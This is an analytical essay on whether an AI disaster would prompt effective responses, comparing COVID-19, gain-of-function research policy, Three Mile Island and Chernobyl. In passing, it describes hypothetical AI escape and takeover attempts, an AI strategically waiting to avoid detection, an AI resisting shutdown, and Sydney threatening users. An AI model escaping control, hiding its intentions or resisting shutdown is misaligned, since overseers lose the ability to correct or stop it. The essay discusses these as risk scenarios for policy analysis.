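# COVID-19, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as analogies for how the world would respond to AI incidents

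## What a warning shot is, and how the historical analogies argue

Some researchers who worry about advanced AI expect AI systems to do limited harm before any system does irreversible harm. They disagree about whether an incident that killed several thousand people would lead governments and AI companies to act well enough to prevent something worse. Many people assume it would, without arguing for it. *Warning Shots Risk in the Age of Epistemological Collapse* describes its author's former assumption that some warning would come, politicians would wake up, and safety laws would arrive in time. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), calls it a fantasy that a large enough shock would make the world "snap into working order".

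Nobody can test in advance how the world would respond to an AI incident, so optimists and pessimists both argue from past disasters, mostly the same three. Pessimists cite COVID-19, the pandemic that began in late 2019, as a warning that institutions failed to act on. It caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, according to *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026). Optimists cite two nuclear accidents as events that led to regulation. At Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a reactor partly melted down in March 1979. At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, a reactor exploded in April 1986 and spread radioactive material across much of Europe.

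### Rival definitions

People on both sides call the smaller disaster a "warning shot", but they mean quite different things by it. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?*, an entry in an online reference work, traces the term in AI safety writing to a 2019 article by the researcher Paul Christiano. According to the entry, some writers count any AI-caused event that raises concern, such as an AI system trying to break out of its safeguards, even if its operators catch it before it does any harm. Others reserve the term for disasters such as mass death.

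Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, belongs with the second group. In the discussion under the forum post *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed if a lab causes a major disaster*, he says he uses "warning shot" to mean just an event in which people perceive AI as having caused "a very large amount of destruction". An event can meet this definition even if people learn nothing from it.

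Other definitions require the event to change people's minds. Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios*, asked for events that would make governments, AI researchers and other relevant people substantially more worried about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final). He required more than half of those who had been sceptical or dismissive to change their minds. His example was an AI system about as smart as a very smart politician, which escapes, tries to take over the world, and gets as far as North Korea before anyone stops it. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* sets a similar threshold of more than half of policy-makers wanting to stop AI development.

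That is a very high bar. Someone replying to Kokotajlo's question in the first months of the pandemic pointed out that COVID-19 would probably fail to meet it as a warning about existential pandemics, and that perhaps no future event would meet it for any existential risk. Kokotajlo thought it was too early to say. If the virus killed millions, he expected most people to see the incompetence behind the deaths and to support more spending on preparedness. He conceded that he had underrated small events, since a series of them could persuade as many sceptics as a single large event.

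A study from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock brought together people who disagreed about AI risk and asked what would change their estimates. The sceptics put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, and said they would raise it to 1% if evaluators found an AI system that could copy itself and avoid shutdown. According to a comment under *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, an escalating series of incidents, ending in 100,000 deaths or more than $10 billion in damage, would raise it only to 0.25%. It is odd, and not encouraging, that a laboratory finding would move them more than 100,000 deaths. But these are people's guesses about their own future opinions, and a real disaster might move them much further.

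Some definitions of "warning shot" assume that warning shots help, which is the point in dispute. The EA Forum's *Warning shot*, a wiki entry on a site for the effective altruism movement, defines the term as a global catastrophe that indirectly reduces existential risk by raising concern about future ones. By that definition, a warning shot cannot fail to help. It makes more sense to define the term by the event alone and use evidence to find out whether people respond sensibly. A warning shot is then an event that does limited harm, or none, and that shows, or that people take to show, that far worse could follow. An AI incident can likewise be defined without assuming any response, as a real event, rather than a laboratory demonstration, in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does.

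### The circularity objection

The essayist Gwern argues in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that the problem goes deeper than loose wording, because a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Someone who promises to take a risk seriously after a warning shot commits to nothing, since they will only count an event as a warning shot if it convinces them. In the pure case nothing bad happens, so an event that one observer considers a warning can seem to another like a minor bug that engineers will patch by the end of the week.

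Gwern's main example is Sydney, the persona of a Microsoft chatbot that threatened users in 2023 but had no means of carrying out its threats. Microsoft patched the behaviour, people made memes and songs about it, and the novelty wore off. Gwern expects most early signs of dangerous behaviour to be similarly clumsy and rather funny, because a system too weak to do damage will also be bad at hiding what it attempts. Near misses in the Cold War were similarly ambiguous. Some people thought they showed how close the world had come to nuclear war, while others thought the danger was overblown because no war had happened. Industrial accidents, too, often follow small faults that cause no harm and that people have reasons to ignore. After the explosion, investigators find many such warnings.

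All this is a strong reason not to wait for a warning that nobody has described in advance, but it doesn't establish Gwern's conclusion that there will be no warning shots. People can still settle on one reading of an ambiguous event. Three Mile Island did not conclusively kill anyone, yet a great many Americans drew a conclusion from it. The objection also has little force against Bensinger's use of the term, where the destruction has already happened and people are arguing about what caused it.

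### Civilizational adequacy

Pessimists usually base their reading of any one disaster on a general view of civilizational adequacy, meaning whether a society's institutions reliably do the obvious useful things about a serious problem. Yudkowsky developed the idea in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), where he generalises the theory of efficient markets to guess where society will succeed or fail at getting something nearly everyone wants.

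Yudkowsky sorts the causes of failure into three kinds. In the first, the people making a decision don't benefit from getting it right. In the second, people who know something can't credibly pass it on to those who need it. The third, which he stresses most, is a bad Nash equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing course alone, even though everyone would be better off if all changed together. A company is in this position if it would gladly slow down alongside its rivals but would lose its market by slowing down alone.

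Institutions don't fail at everything. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves praise American aviation, where investigators study every crash in exhaustive detail and there is less than one fatal accident per twenty million flight hours. A society can handle aircraft safety adequately and something else very badly, so we should be cautious about judging a whole civilization by its response to one pandemic. Yudkowsky also warns in *Living in an Inadequate World*, another chapter of the book, that a sloppy thinker will find inadequacy "whether or not it's there" every time they look for it.

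The application to disasters comes from an earlier essay, Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), which states what he calls the law of continued failure. His example is a country, evidently modeled on the United States and its Social Security numbers, that uses a nine-digit number, stored as plain text, as the password for all its bank accounts and credit applications. Yudkowsky claims that even after a hundred million of these passwords leak, the country will not fix the problem, because a country competent enough to react well to the leak would never have set up such a system. He allows an exception for institutions that already do nearly everything right and go wrong in one or two steps. NASA after the Apollo 1 fire, which killed the whole crew in 1967, would be a case. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the engineers were close enough to a working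 spacecraft to find the fault, and six of the seven later missions sent to land on the moon landed there. Bensinger similarly says that if a warning shot did turn failure into success on AI, he would infer that civilization had already been very close to succeeding.

This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it has a weakness as a law, because a believer can explain any recovery by saying that the institution must have been nearly adequate all along. Testing it would require judging how adequate an institution was before the disaster, without using what it did afterwards as evidence. People who cite COVID-19 or Three Mile Island seldom do this.

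The same essay also makes the claim in its title, which readers often confuse with the law. Yudkowsky begins with an experiment that Latané and Darley published in 1968. Groups of three students filled out questionnaires while smoke seeped into the room, and in five of the eight groups nobody reacted or reported it. In later variations, students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned apathy. Yudkowsky argues that people hold back more from fear of looking foolish than from doubt about the fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it makes the danger common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard the alarm, so nobody loses face by leaving.

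He argues that no such alarm will sound for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do roughly whatever a human mind can, and that the signs of its approach will always be open to dispute. Events since then have mostly supported him. AISafety.info's *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists feats that people once proposed as the signal, such as winning at chess and Go, passing a Turing test, creating art and driving cars. Machines have now done all of these, but this did not lead to general agreement that AGI was imminent.

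Still, the essay is about how near AGI is, and a disaster is a different sort of evidence. Thousands of deaths are harder to dismiss than a game of Go. But a disaster might well fail to make the larger danger common knowledge along with the smaller one. Everyone could agree that an AI system had crippled a hospital network and still disagree about whether a future system could escape human control altogether.

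### How much time a warning leaves

A warning also has to come early enough for people to act on it. In a slow takeoff, advanced AI arrives over years of visible economic change, and weaker systems have time to fail in public while people can still correct them. In a fast takeoff, it arrives suddenly, and a legislature that needs two years to pass a law may not have that long.

Kokotajlo doubted in 2020 that there would be much to see in either case. He thought the range of ability between too stupid to frighten anyone and too smart to fail at a takeover was very narrow, and that a system inside it would probably realise this and wait. A good reply under his question was that the range may be narrow for an AI system that tries to seize a country, but need not be for one that kills many people without attempting a takeover. More recently, *Preparing for a Warning Shot* has argued that the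 old expectation of no meaningful warnings looks weaker, partly because AI systems have turned out to be jagged, meaning strong at some tasks and poor at others. A jagged system could do serious damage and still be clumsy enough to get caught.

### The form of the argument

Whichever disaster people cite, the argument has the same four steps.

1. A past event was a warning of something worse.
2. Institutions responded to it in a certain way.
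3. An AI incident would be similar in the respects that matter.
4. So institutions would respond to the AI incident in a similar way.

The analogy with COVID-19 predicts neglect after an AI incident, while the analogy with Three Mile Island predicts rules so heavy that the industry stops growing. Both arguments have the same form, so the disagreement is mostly about which past events AI incidents would resemble. Forecasters call this choosing a reference class, the set of past cases used to predict a new one. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* groups AI with nuclear power, arguing that a pandemic is a natural phenomenon, whereas a reactor accident gives the public an industry to blame.

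An argument from COVID-19 also has to specify what the pandemic was a warning about. It could be a warning about natural pandemics, laboratory leaks, or biological weapons, and a government might respond well to one of these threats and ignore the others.

A careful pessimist doesn't have to claim that governments always fail. A more modest defence of the COVID-19 comparison, made in the discussion of Soares's *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), is that there may never be another test as close to the AI case, so people should learn what they can from this one and put less hope in governments doing far better than they ever have. That is reasonable, though a single test justifies only a small change of mind.

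### Four kinds of response

The second step is also ambiguous, because "institutions responded" can mean at least four things. The public may become alarmed. Governments may make new rules. Those rules may lower the larger risk that the event pointed to, which an effective response has to do. And companies may change how they build, test and release their products, whether or not a law requires it.

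People in this debate often shift from one of these to another. The author who groups AI with nuclear power predicts new rules, and expects them to resemble the US response to September 11, 2001, which brought new agencies, bigger budgets and "a war in the wrong country". Bensinger denies that a warning shot would take civilization from failing massively at the problem to handling it reasonably well. Both could be right. In *RobBensinger's Shortform*, he also suggests that new rules might do harm. The strictest rules may appear in the most safety-conscious places, where they would slow careful researchers more than reckless ones, and people who misunderstand the problem may aim the rules at the wrong thing.

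Changes inside companies can mislead in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that when an AI system misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, rather than working out exactly what went wrong, as NASA did after the fire. Customers see a better product, but the cause of the behaviour may still be there.

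## COVID-19 as a warning that institutions wasted

People who cite the pandemic draw two different arguments from it. One is about how governments behaved while the virus was spreading, and is used against the hope that a slow takeoff would be safer than a fast one. The other is about what governments did afterwards to restrict research that could start another pandemic. A government could respond badly to the outbreak and still restrict that research well, so the two arguments need to be tested separately.

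### Krakovna's argument about slow takeoff

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, made the first argument in 2020, a few months into the pandemic. She began with the usual reasons for preferring a slow takeoff, which are that society could learn from the failures of weaker AI systems, act on warning signs, and agree in time that it had a serious problem. She argued that the pandemic had offered all of these opportunities and most of the world's institutions had missed them.

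Health authorities drew some useful lessons from SARS, which is caused by a related coronavirus, but failed to apply them to COVID-19, which people could spread without having symptoms. Krakovna expected general AI to differ from weaker AI in ways that would cause similar problems. Experts had predicted a coronavirus outbreak for years, and Western governments had at least a month to prepare while the epidemic spread in China. Most of them didn't use that time to stock up on protective equipment or build up testing. These were cheap precautions against a well-known danger, so the failure to take them is a bad sign for dangers that are harder to picture. Agreement that the virus was a serious threat also came late. People were still dismissing it as "just like the flu" in March 2020, and anyone who wanted to act in time had to risk looking hysterical.

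She concluded that, unless institutions improved, a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one. She also told a commenter that the pandemic had changed her estimate of AI risk only a little.

In a later note she added evidence on both sides. The British government delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant because it didn't want to "cancel Christmas", and several countries banned travel to keep out Omicron when it was already spreading there. But she believed governments had generally moved faster against Omicron than against the original virus. This gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least when a new warning resembles one they have already faced.

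That last condition may be hard to meet with AI. Nick Beckstead, a researcher on global catastrophic risks, pointed out in 2015 that reactions to a warning tend to be too specific. People often invoke the 1918 influenza pandemic when they argue for better biosecurity, but the pandemic did much less to make people prepare for nuclear war, and Beckstead doubted that a deadlier one would have changed this. The lessons of SARS failed to transfer even to another coronavirus. A government that learned to deal with AI-assisted fraud might be no better prepared for an AI system that resists shutdown.

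### Replies to Krakovna

Rohin Shah, who covered the post in his newsletter on alignment research, thought AI would differ from the pandemic in three ways. The first was that the pandemic had created new problems, such as a shortage of masks when no unaffected country was left to sell them, but he expected the causes of misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its makers didn't intend, to stay much the same as systems grow more powerful. Krakovna replied that anyone could have predicted the mask shortage. Another commenter listed failures that had nothing to do with the novelty of the problems. He said the US drug regulator obstructed the expansion of testing, hospitals were slow to start reusing protective equipment, and governments took three weeks to lock down after simple arithmetic had shown they needed to. Shah then added a note to his comment conceding that novelty didn't explain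 the failure.

Shah kept his other two objections. One was that most institutions had acted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March 2020, which was probably too slow for a virus but would be ample if governments had several years to make decisions about AI. The other was that society can only limit the damage from a new disease, whereas it can avoid deploying a dangerous AI system. Krakovna answered that people can prevent some pandemics too, by reducing contact with wild animals and improving laboratory safety. Her answer weakens the objection about prevention but doesn't address the one about time. If AI takeoff lasts for years, a two-month delay in 2020 is only weak evidence that governments would be too late. Shah admitted, though, that AI might never produce the moment of crisis that makes governments hurry.

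Matthew Barnett, another commenter, thought the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff. The virus spread worldwide within months of being discovered, and only careful data analysis showed that it was worse than seasonal flu. In a slow takeoff, AI would already be doing much of the economy's work, and its effects would be as obvious as those of cars. Krakovna partly agreed. She thought the scramble of early 2020 resembled a takeoff lasting months, while the poor preparation beforehand, despite swine flu, bird flu and Ebola, resembled a slow one. She also doubted that familiar AI would make people worry about more powerful AI. If every home had a general-purpose robot, some people would take the risks more seriously, but others would say that their robot had never tried to take over the world.

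So her argument is strongest about the years before 2020, and it applies to most governments rather than all of them. One commenter noted that the median European country had more than ten times as many deaths per million as the best performers, such as Taiwan, so institutions could evidently do well with the information available at the time. That is less reassuring for AI, because Taiwan could protect its own people whatever Europe did, while a careful AI company can't protect the public from a system that a careless rival has built.

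Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, drew a different lesson from the pandemic. He predicted that AI risk would become politicised, and that a dangerous AI system would easily find human allies to obstruct any effective response. Improving institutions would then require reforming democratic politics, and he thought someone would already have found any easy way to do that. Risky virus research did become a partisan issue in the United States after COVID-19, but the partisanship eventually helped produce restrictions.

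### Soares's argument about gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities in the laboratory. The disputed kind makes the pathogen more transmissible or more deadly. Its defenders say it helps them design vaccines and predict how viruses will evolve, while critics fear that an altered virus will escape. Researchers still disagree about whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident.

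In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, Nate Soares recalls advising effective altruists in early 2021 to do everything possible to make the government sane about biological risk, as a practice run for AI. He thought biological risk was a far easier problem. Many biology laboratories depend on public money, and he described the economic forces behind the riskiest research as "half-a-dozen researchers thinking it's cool and might be helpful". AI has enormous commercial forces behind it, and the argument that it will end in catastrophe is murkier and more abstract. Yet by October 2022, after a pandemic that had killed millions, advocates had achieved "approximately nothing" despite what he calls a valiant effort. Governments kept funding the dangerous research and neglecting vaccine infrastructure. Soares inferred that they would not coordinate on AI after a warning shot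 either, as the law of continued failure predicts.

Soares had heard two replies. One was that AI might need only small and fairly crude help from governments, a view he said he didn't understand. The other was that governments may listen to senior people, and sensible advisers will be more senior by the time AI becomes dangerous. He had some sympathy for this, but he thought optimists now had to explain why such advisers would be so much more effective in 2041 than they had been in 2021.

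Soares and Yudkowsky repeated the argument in August 2025, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, in a form that did not depend on where the virus came from. They argued that even a remote chance that such research had just killed millions should have been enough to ban the riskiest of it, since few people do it and its benefits so far have been negligible. They wrote that it continued "largely unfettered" around the world, and suggested that politicisation might have made the problem harder to fix than before the pandemic. In a note, they conceded that the United States seemed inclined to stop publicly funding it.

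One reader of Soares's post objected that governments had mostly concluded that the virus came from animals, so in their view there had been no warning shot about laboratories. Bensinger answered that governments were also neglecting investment in vaccines, which protect against both natural and engineered viruses. He added that going from a possible laboratory leak to a definite one takes only a small leap of imagination, much smaller than going from a clumsy AI system to a superintelligent one.

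### Whether failing at an easy task predicts failing at a hard one

Kokotajlo replied to Soares that a government is big and varied enough to fail at one task and succeed at a harder one. He argued that COVID-19 was only one example and left perhaps a 10% hope that governments would behave sanely about AI. He asked for cases where they had done well, and suggested the ban on biological weapons and the response to Y2K, the fault that would have made many computers misread the year 2000. Other commenters added the taboo on chemical weapons, the slow spread of nuclear weapons, and the ban on CFCs, which were destroying the ozone layer.

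Most of these tasks were probably easier than they look. Kaj Sotala recalled that Anders Sandberg had studied the question and found that things are easy to ban when nobody wants them much. Chemical weapons are not very effective in modern warfare, and manufacturers had good substitutes for CFCs. Y2K was easy because every organisation had its own reasons to repair its computers, and nobody could dispute the deadline.

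Nuclear weapons are a better counterexample, because many governments would like to have them. One commenter argued that limiting their spread must have been much harder than banning gain-of-function research would be, which would show that governments can fail at something easy and succeed at something hard. Another replied that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop the spread and could pressure smaller states that relied on them for protection. In a parallel discussion, Bensinger quoted Yudkowsky's argument that AI is harder to control because bombs require uranium and advanced centrifuges and don't make money. Yudkowsky argued that AI becomes more profitable as it becomes more powerful, until it crosses a dangerous threshold that nobody can locate in advance.

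The early history of the bomb also offers a less welcome precedent. Another commenter pointed out that Western governments did listen when the physicist Leo Szilard, with Einstein's help, warned them that an atomic bomb was feasible, and that they responded by building one as fast as they could.

The strict form of Soares's argument, in which failure at the easier task rules out success at the harder one, still doesn't hold. A government's failure to restrict an unpopular branch of virology is some evidence that it would also fail with AI, but not nearly enough to show that AI policy can't work.

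### How hard advocates tried

Soares's argument also depends on the effort having been real, and several readers doubted that it was. One said that nobody had listed any campaigns or even policy papers. Another had not heard of any effective altruist project aimed at gain-of-function research. A third reported that far more people at effective altruism conferences were interested in AI policy than in biological risk, and that most of those who did work on biology worked on something other than gain-of-function research.

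President Biden's Build Back Better plan originally included $30 billion for pandemic preparedness, but the money was later dropped. One commenter blamed weak grassroots support and a lobby that had the connections to get the money onto the agenda but lacked the power to keep it there. Someone else pointed out that Congress was still approving or discussing smaller sums.

A commenter based in Britain had the opposite impression from Soares. They thought influencing policy during the pandemic was easy, effective and neglected, and were disappointed only that people weren't doing more of it. Both accounts are individual experiences, but the contrast suggests that results varied with the country and with what advocates asked for.

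If hardly anyone tried, the lack of results is weak evidence about governments. One reader pointed out that it may be evidence about the advocates, since people who think gain-of-function research is an obvious target and still don't campaign against it may not do much better on AI. Soares was also judging the results less than three years after the pandemic began, while a commenter who knew the wider policy world said that activists there expect major legislation to take six to ten years, with many failures along the way.

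### What governments have done since

When Soares wrote, the record was about as bad as he claimed. The US government stopped funding some gain-of-function research in 2014, three years after a public uproar, but let the moratorium lapse in 2017. A 2021 Senate bill would have made the moratorium permanent and cut off federal funding to any institution that did such research, but it stalled.

In May 2024, the Biden White House tightened its rules for research on risky pathogens. It did so because of the pandemic and concern about US-funded experiments on bat viruses in Wuhan, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The new rules would require special review for more studies, though they were narrower than an earlier proposal. Universities prepared for them to take effect on May 6, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent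 Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On May 5, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them.

His executive order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), called for an immediate end to federal funding of dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other countries without adequate oversight. It also called for suspending such funding at home until a new policy was ready, due within 120 days. The order cites COVID-19 as having revealed the risk. The deadline passed in early September without a policy, and Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported signs that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) was still funding risky virology.

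The new policy came on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, and recreating an extinct one. An independent board will review borderline projects. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

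NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a late-July notice, kept every project the agency had flagged on hold until it issued detailed guidance, which was due by mid-November. Once the guidance and the review board are in place, the projects can go to review, and some may resume.

The ban also has large gaps. It doesn't stop privately funded work, although institutions that receive federal research money must report any such work they know of. According to the policy, stopping all such research would take new legislation. Designing a dangerous organism purely on a computer is generally still legal and eligible for funding. The US government can only encourage other countries to follow.

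It is harder to judge whether the ban makes an engineered pandemic less likely. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said that agencies could implement the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The main American society of microbiologists warned that broad definitions would hamper the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. An article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reports that 40 projects were paused in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so pausing that work probably does little to prevent the next pandemic.

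In May 2025 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) also adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement, but they left a central part of it to an annex. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported that negotiators were still discussing in September 2026 what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential. Two months later, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target for the annex. Countries can't sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex, so it doesn't yet bind anyone. Even if adopted, the annex would mostly help the world respond to an outbreak, and wouldn't stop a laboratory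 from causing one.

So "nothing was done" is no longer true of federally funded research in the United States, the country Soares was mostly complaining about. It is still close to the truth for private research and for the global ban he most wanted.

### Whether the ban changes the argument

The ban fits fairly well with an argument that Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made in a debate with Yudkowsky before it existed. Ngo saw COVID-19 as evidence of government failure, but also of how wary people are of new technology. He argued that strong forces already held back nuclear power, vaccines and genetic engineering, and that similar forces might hold back AI. A critic objected that such a world would surely have banned gain-of-function research. Ngo answered that opposition to technology is not even approximately rational, so it needn't fall on the most dangerous kinds first. He also pointed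 out that governments had banned this research once, but the ban hadn't lasted.

The restrictions of 2025 and 2026 look like that sort of opposition. They are broad and loosely worded, and the administration that imposed them blamed its predecessor for recklessness. They also rest on executive authority, so a later president could drop them. This suggests that an AI warning shot could lead to real restrictions even if expert advisers fail to secure them, but the restrictions might be poorly targeted and arrive years later. A six-year delay would be too long in many slow-takeoff scenarios, let alone fast ones.

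The ban weakens Soares's original argument more than it weakens Bensinger's defence of it. Bensinger argued that AI is a harder problem than any that governments have managed, including nuclear weapons and Y2K, so a plan that relies on governments needs clear signs that advocates can get at least one of them to outperform every government in history. The ban was late and partial and covered only one kind of research funding, so it is not such a sign.

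This view never depended much on the pandemic, though. Bensinger called the claim overdetermined and doubted that it needed more data. In 2022 a commenter asked Soares whether his estimate of the value of warning shots would change noticeably if governments restricted gain-of-function research within a year. The restrictions took nearly four years, and by Bensinger's reasoning they should hardly change the estimate. But someone who thinks AI needs only moderately competent regulation has reason to be a little more hopeful than in 2022.

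## Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as accidents that brought regulation

The writer David Chapman argued that governments went back to ignoring pandemics after COVID-19, so they would ignore an AI disaster too. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, cites Three Mile Island in reply to him.

The author recalls that American activists had said for years that nuclear power was unsafe. Nuclear scientists answered that a meltdown was impossible and that television had misinformed the activists. Then a reactor melted down, and the activists got the government to regulate nuclear power so heavily that new plants were no longer worth building, no matter how much the technology improved.

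The author thinks the response to these accidents differed from the response to the pandemic because there was an industry to blame. Large technology companies are already unpopular, and if the press could blame one of them for millions of deaths, the author expects that AI research would be nearly shut down, and perhaps much of venture capital too.

Commenters quickly pointed out that COVID-19 may have come from a laboratory, in which case there was someone to blame. The post already addresses this, arguing that American virology laboratories escaped restrictions because the virus did not come from one of them and the public did not generalise. But people who don't generalise from a Chinese laboratory to an American one might not generalise from one AI company to its rivals either. The later American limits on gain-of-function funding suggest that blame can lead to restrictions, though slowly,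 even when the cause is disputed.

Other objections concern what governments can restrict. A country can prevent meltdowns on its own soil whatever its neighbours do, but if it banned AI research, the research would continue elsewhere. Nuclear restrictions also applied mostly to civilian power plants, not military work. One commenter suggested that the AI equivalent would be a ban on ordinary people buying powerful chips while laboratories kept working towards AGI. When another asked how banning "stuff like the stuff that caused That One Big Accident" would slow AGI much, a defender of the post replied that it might delay AGI a little, which is a much weaker claim than the one in the post's title.

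AI regulation has one political advantage over pandemic preparation. Preparing for a pandemic requires public money, which voters notice, whereas the main loss from restricting an industry is growth that nobody ever sees.

### Why Americans were so alarmed

The Three Mile Island accident began with a mechanical fault at four in the morning on March 28, 1979. For four days neither the plant's managers nor the government knew how bad it was. President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, to investigate. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the operators had turned a potentially minor incident into a serious one by shutting off the emergency cooling.

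According to official accounts, the Three Mile Island accident had almost no health effects. *The unsustainable legacy of the Nuclear Age* (2018) cites research at Penn State that found a possible correlation between the accident and thyroid cancers in nearby counties, but this does not prove that the accident caused them.

Support among Americans for building new nuclear plants fell from about 60% before the Three Mile Island accident to about 45% just afterwards, and the share with no opinion fell from over 20% to under 10%. Support recovered after a few months, then dropped again when an official report on the accident set off a second round of news coverage. By 1984 nearly two-thirds of Americans opposed expanding nuclear power, according to *The United States Must Avoid AI’s Chernobyl Moment* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS.

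Part of the reason was *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a near-meltdown and a utility that covers it up, which had opened in more than six hundred cinemas twelve days before the accident. One character warns that a meltdown could make "an area the size of Pennsylvania" permanently uninhabitable (Walker, *Three Mile Island*, 2004). News magazines compared the accident to the film, and in the first week the accident took up 40% of the evening television news.

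The utility and its federal regulator increased the public's fear by contradicting each other. A spokesman for the utility said there was absolutely no risk of a meltdown, and soon afterwards the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said one was possible. Many residents who fled cited the conflicting information as their reason. Ignorance of the technology also added to the fear. In one poll, 36% of respondents thought the accident would produce a mushroom cloud. So people don't need to understand AI to be frightened by an AI incident, and a company that issues false reassurances may frighten them more.

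Alarm alone did not change policy, however. American opponents of nuclear power had allies in the larger environmental movement and in the campaign against nuclear weapons. French opponents had no such allies and no political party behind them, and they failed to stop new plants, even though nuclear power was no more popular in France than in countries where opponents succeeded.

An accident's size did not reliably predict how much attention it received. Earlier American nuclear accidents had killed people but attracted far less attention than Three Mile Island. In Europe, how strongly each country reacted to Chernobyl had little to do with how much the radiation had harmed it. This makes it hard to predict which AI incident would alarm the public. Three Mile Island is also only one case, and a film about a nuclear accident happened to open in the same month.

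### Whether the accident stopped reactor building

The LessWrong post treats the accident as the reason American utilities stopped building reactors. The timing doesn't fit. The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, a statistical yearbook from the US government, gives these figures:

| Year | New orders | Orders cancelled | Operable reactors at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
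| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 55 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 57 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 63 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 67 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 70 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 69 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 71 |
| 1986 | 0 | 2 | 101 |
| 1990 | 0 | 1 | 112 |

Orders for new reactors collapsed between 1973 and 1975, at least four years before the Three Mile Island accident. Utilities eventually cancelled 124 reactors, 53 of them by the end of 1978.

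The main cause seems to have been money. In the second half of 1974, utilities put off about half of all nuclear projects because their finances were worsening and they expected to sell less electricity than planned, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. The earlier boom was also partly artificial, so orders probably could not have continued at the 1973 pace. Walker describes how General Electric agreed in 1963 to build an entire plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money but hoping to create a market. Westinghouse followed, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars before they stopped offering such contracts.

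The accident may still have mattered. Utilities ordered only two reactors in 1978, but they ordered none in the following 25 years. The NRC issued no full-power operating licences in 1979, and no construction permits after that year. Fear of another accident could have prevented a recovery in orders, or led to new requirements that made half-built plants too expensive to finish. The yearly totals are not enough to separate these effects from those of high costs and weak demand.

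Nuclear power's share of American electricity grew after Three Mile Island, from 11% in 1979 to 19% in 1990, as utilities finished many of the 92 additional plants that had construction permits when Kemeny's commission reported. Public opposition to nuclear power helped keep an unprofitable business from reviving, which is easier than stopping a profitable one. AI companies with eager customers and investors would be in a much stronger position than the utilities of 1979.

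### Chernobyl

Chernobyl was a far larger disaster than Three Mile Island. The Soviet government waited 36 hours before telling local residents, and other countries learned of it when Swedish monitors picked up radiation in the air. The emergency response and clean-up involved more than 500,000 people and cost an estimated $68 billion.

The international response to Chernobyl was quick and fairly well targeted. In 1986, governments agreed two conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body for nuclear matters. One commits them to notify other states of an accident that could affect them. This addressed the secrecy that had left much of Europe uninformed, though it would not prevent a meltdown. The other convention commits them to help in a radiological emergency. Engineers also studied and upgraded the other reactors of Chernobyl's type, whose design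 flaws had contributed to the explosion.

Some countries went further and gave up nuclear power. In Italy's 1987 referendum, almost 80% of voters supported repealing three laws, as *The "go-stop-go" of Italian civil nuclear programs* (2017) recounts. The three questions concerned the siting of new plants, payments to the towns that hosted them, and the national utility's projects abroad, and none was about closing the plants. The government still took the result as a verdict on nuclear power. It closed one plant and suspended plans for another, and within a few years Italy had no working reactors.

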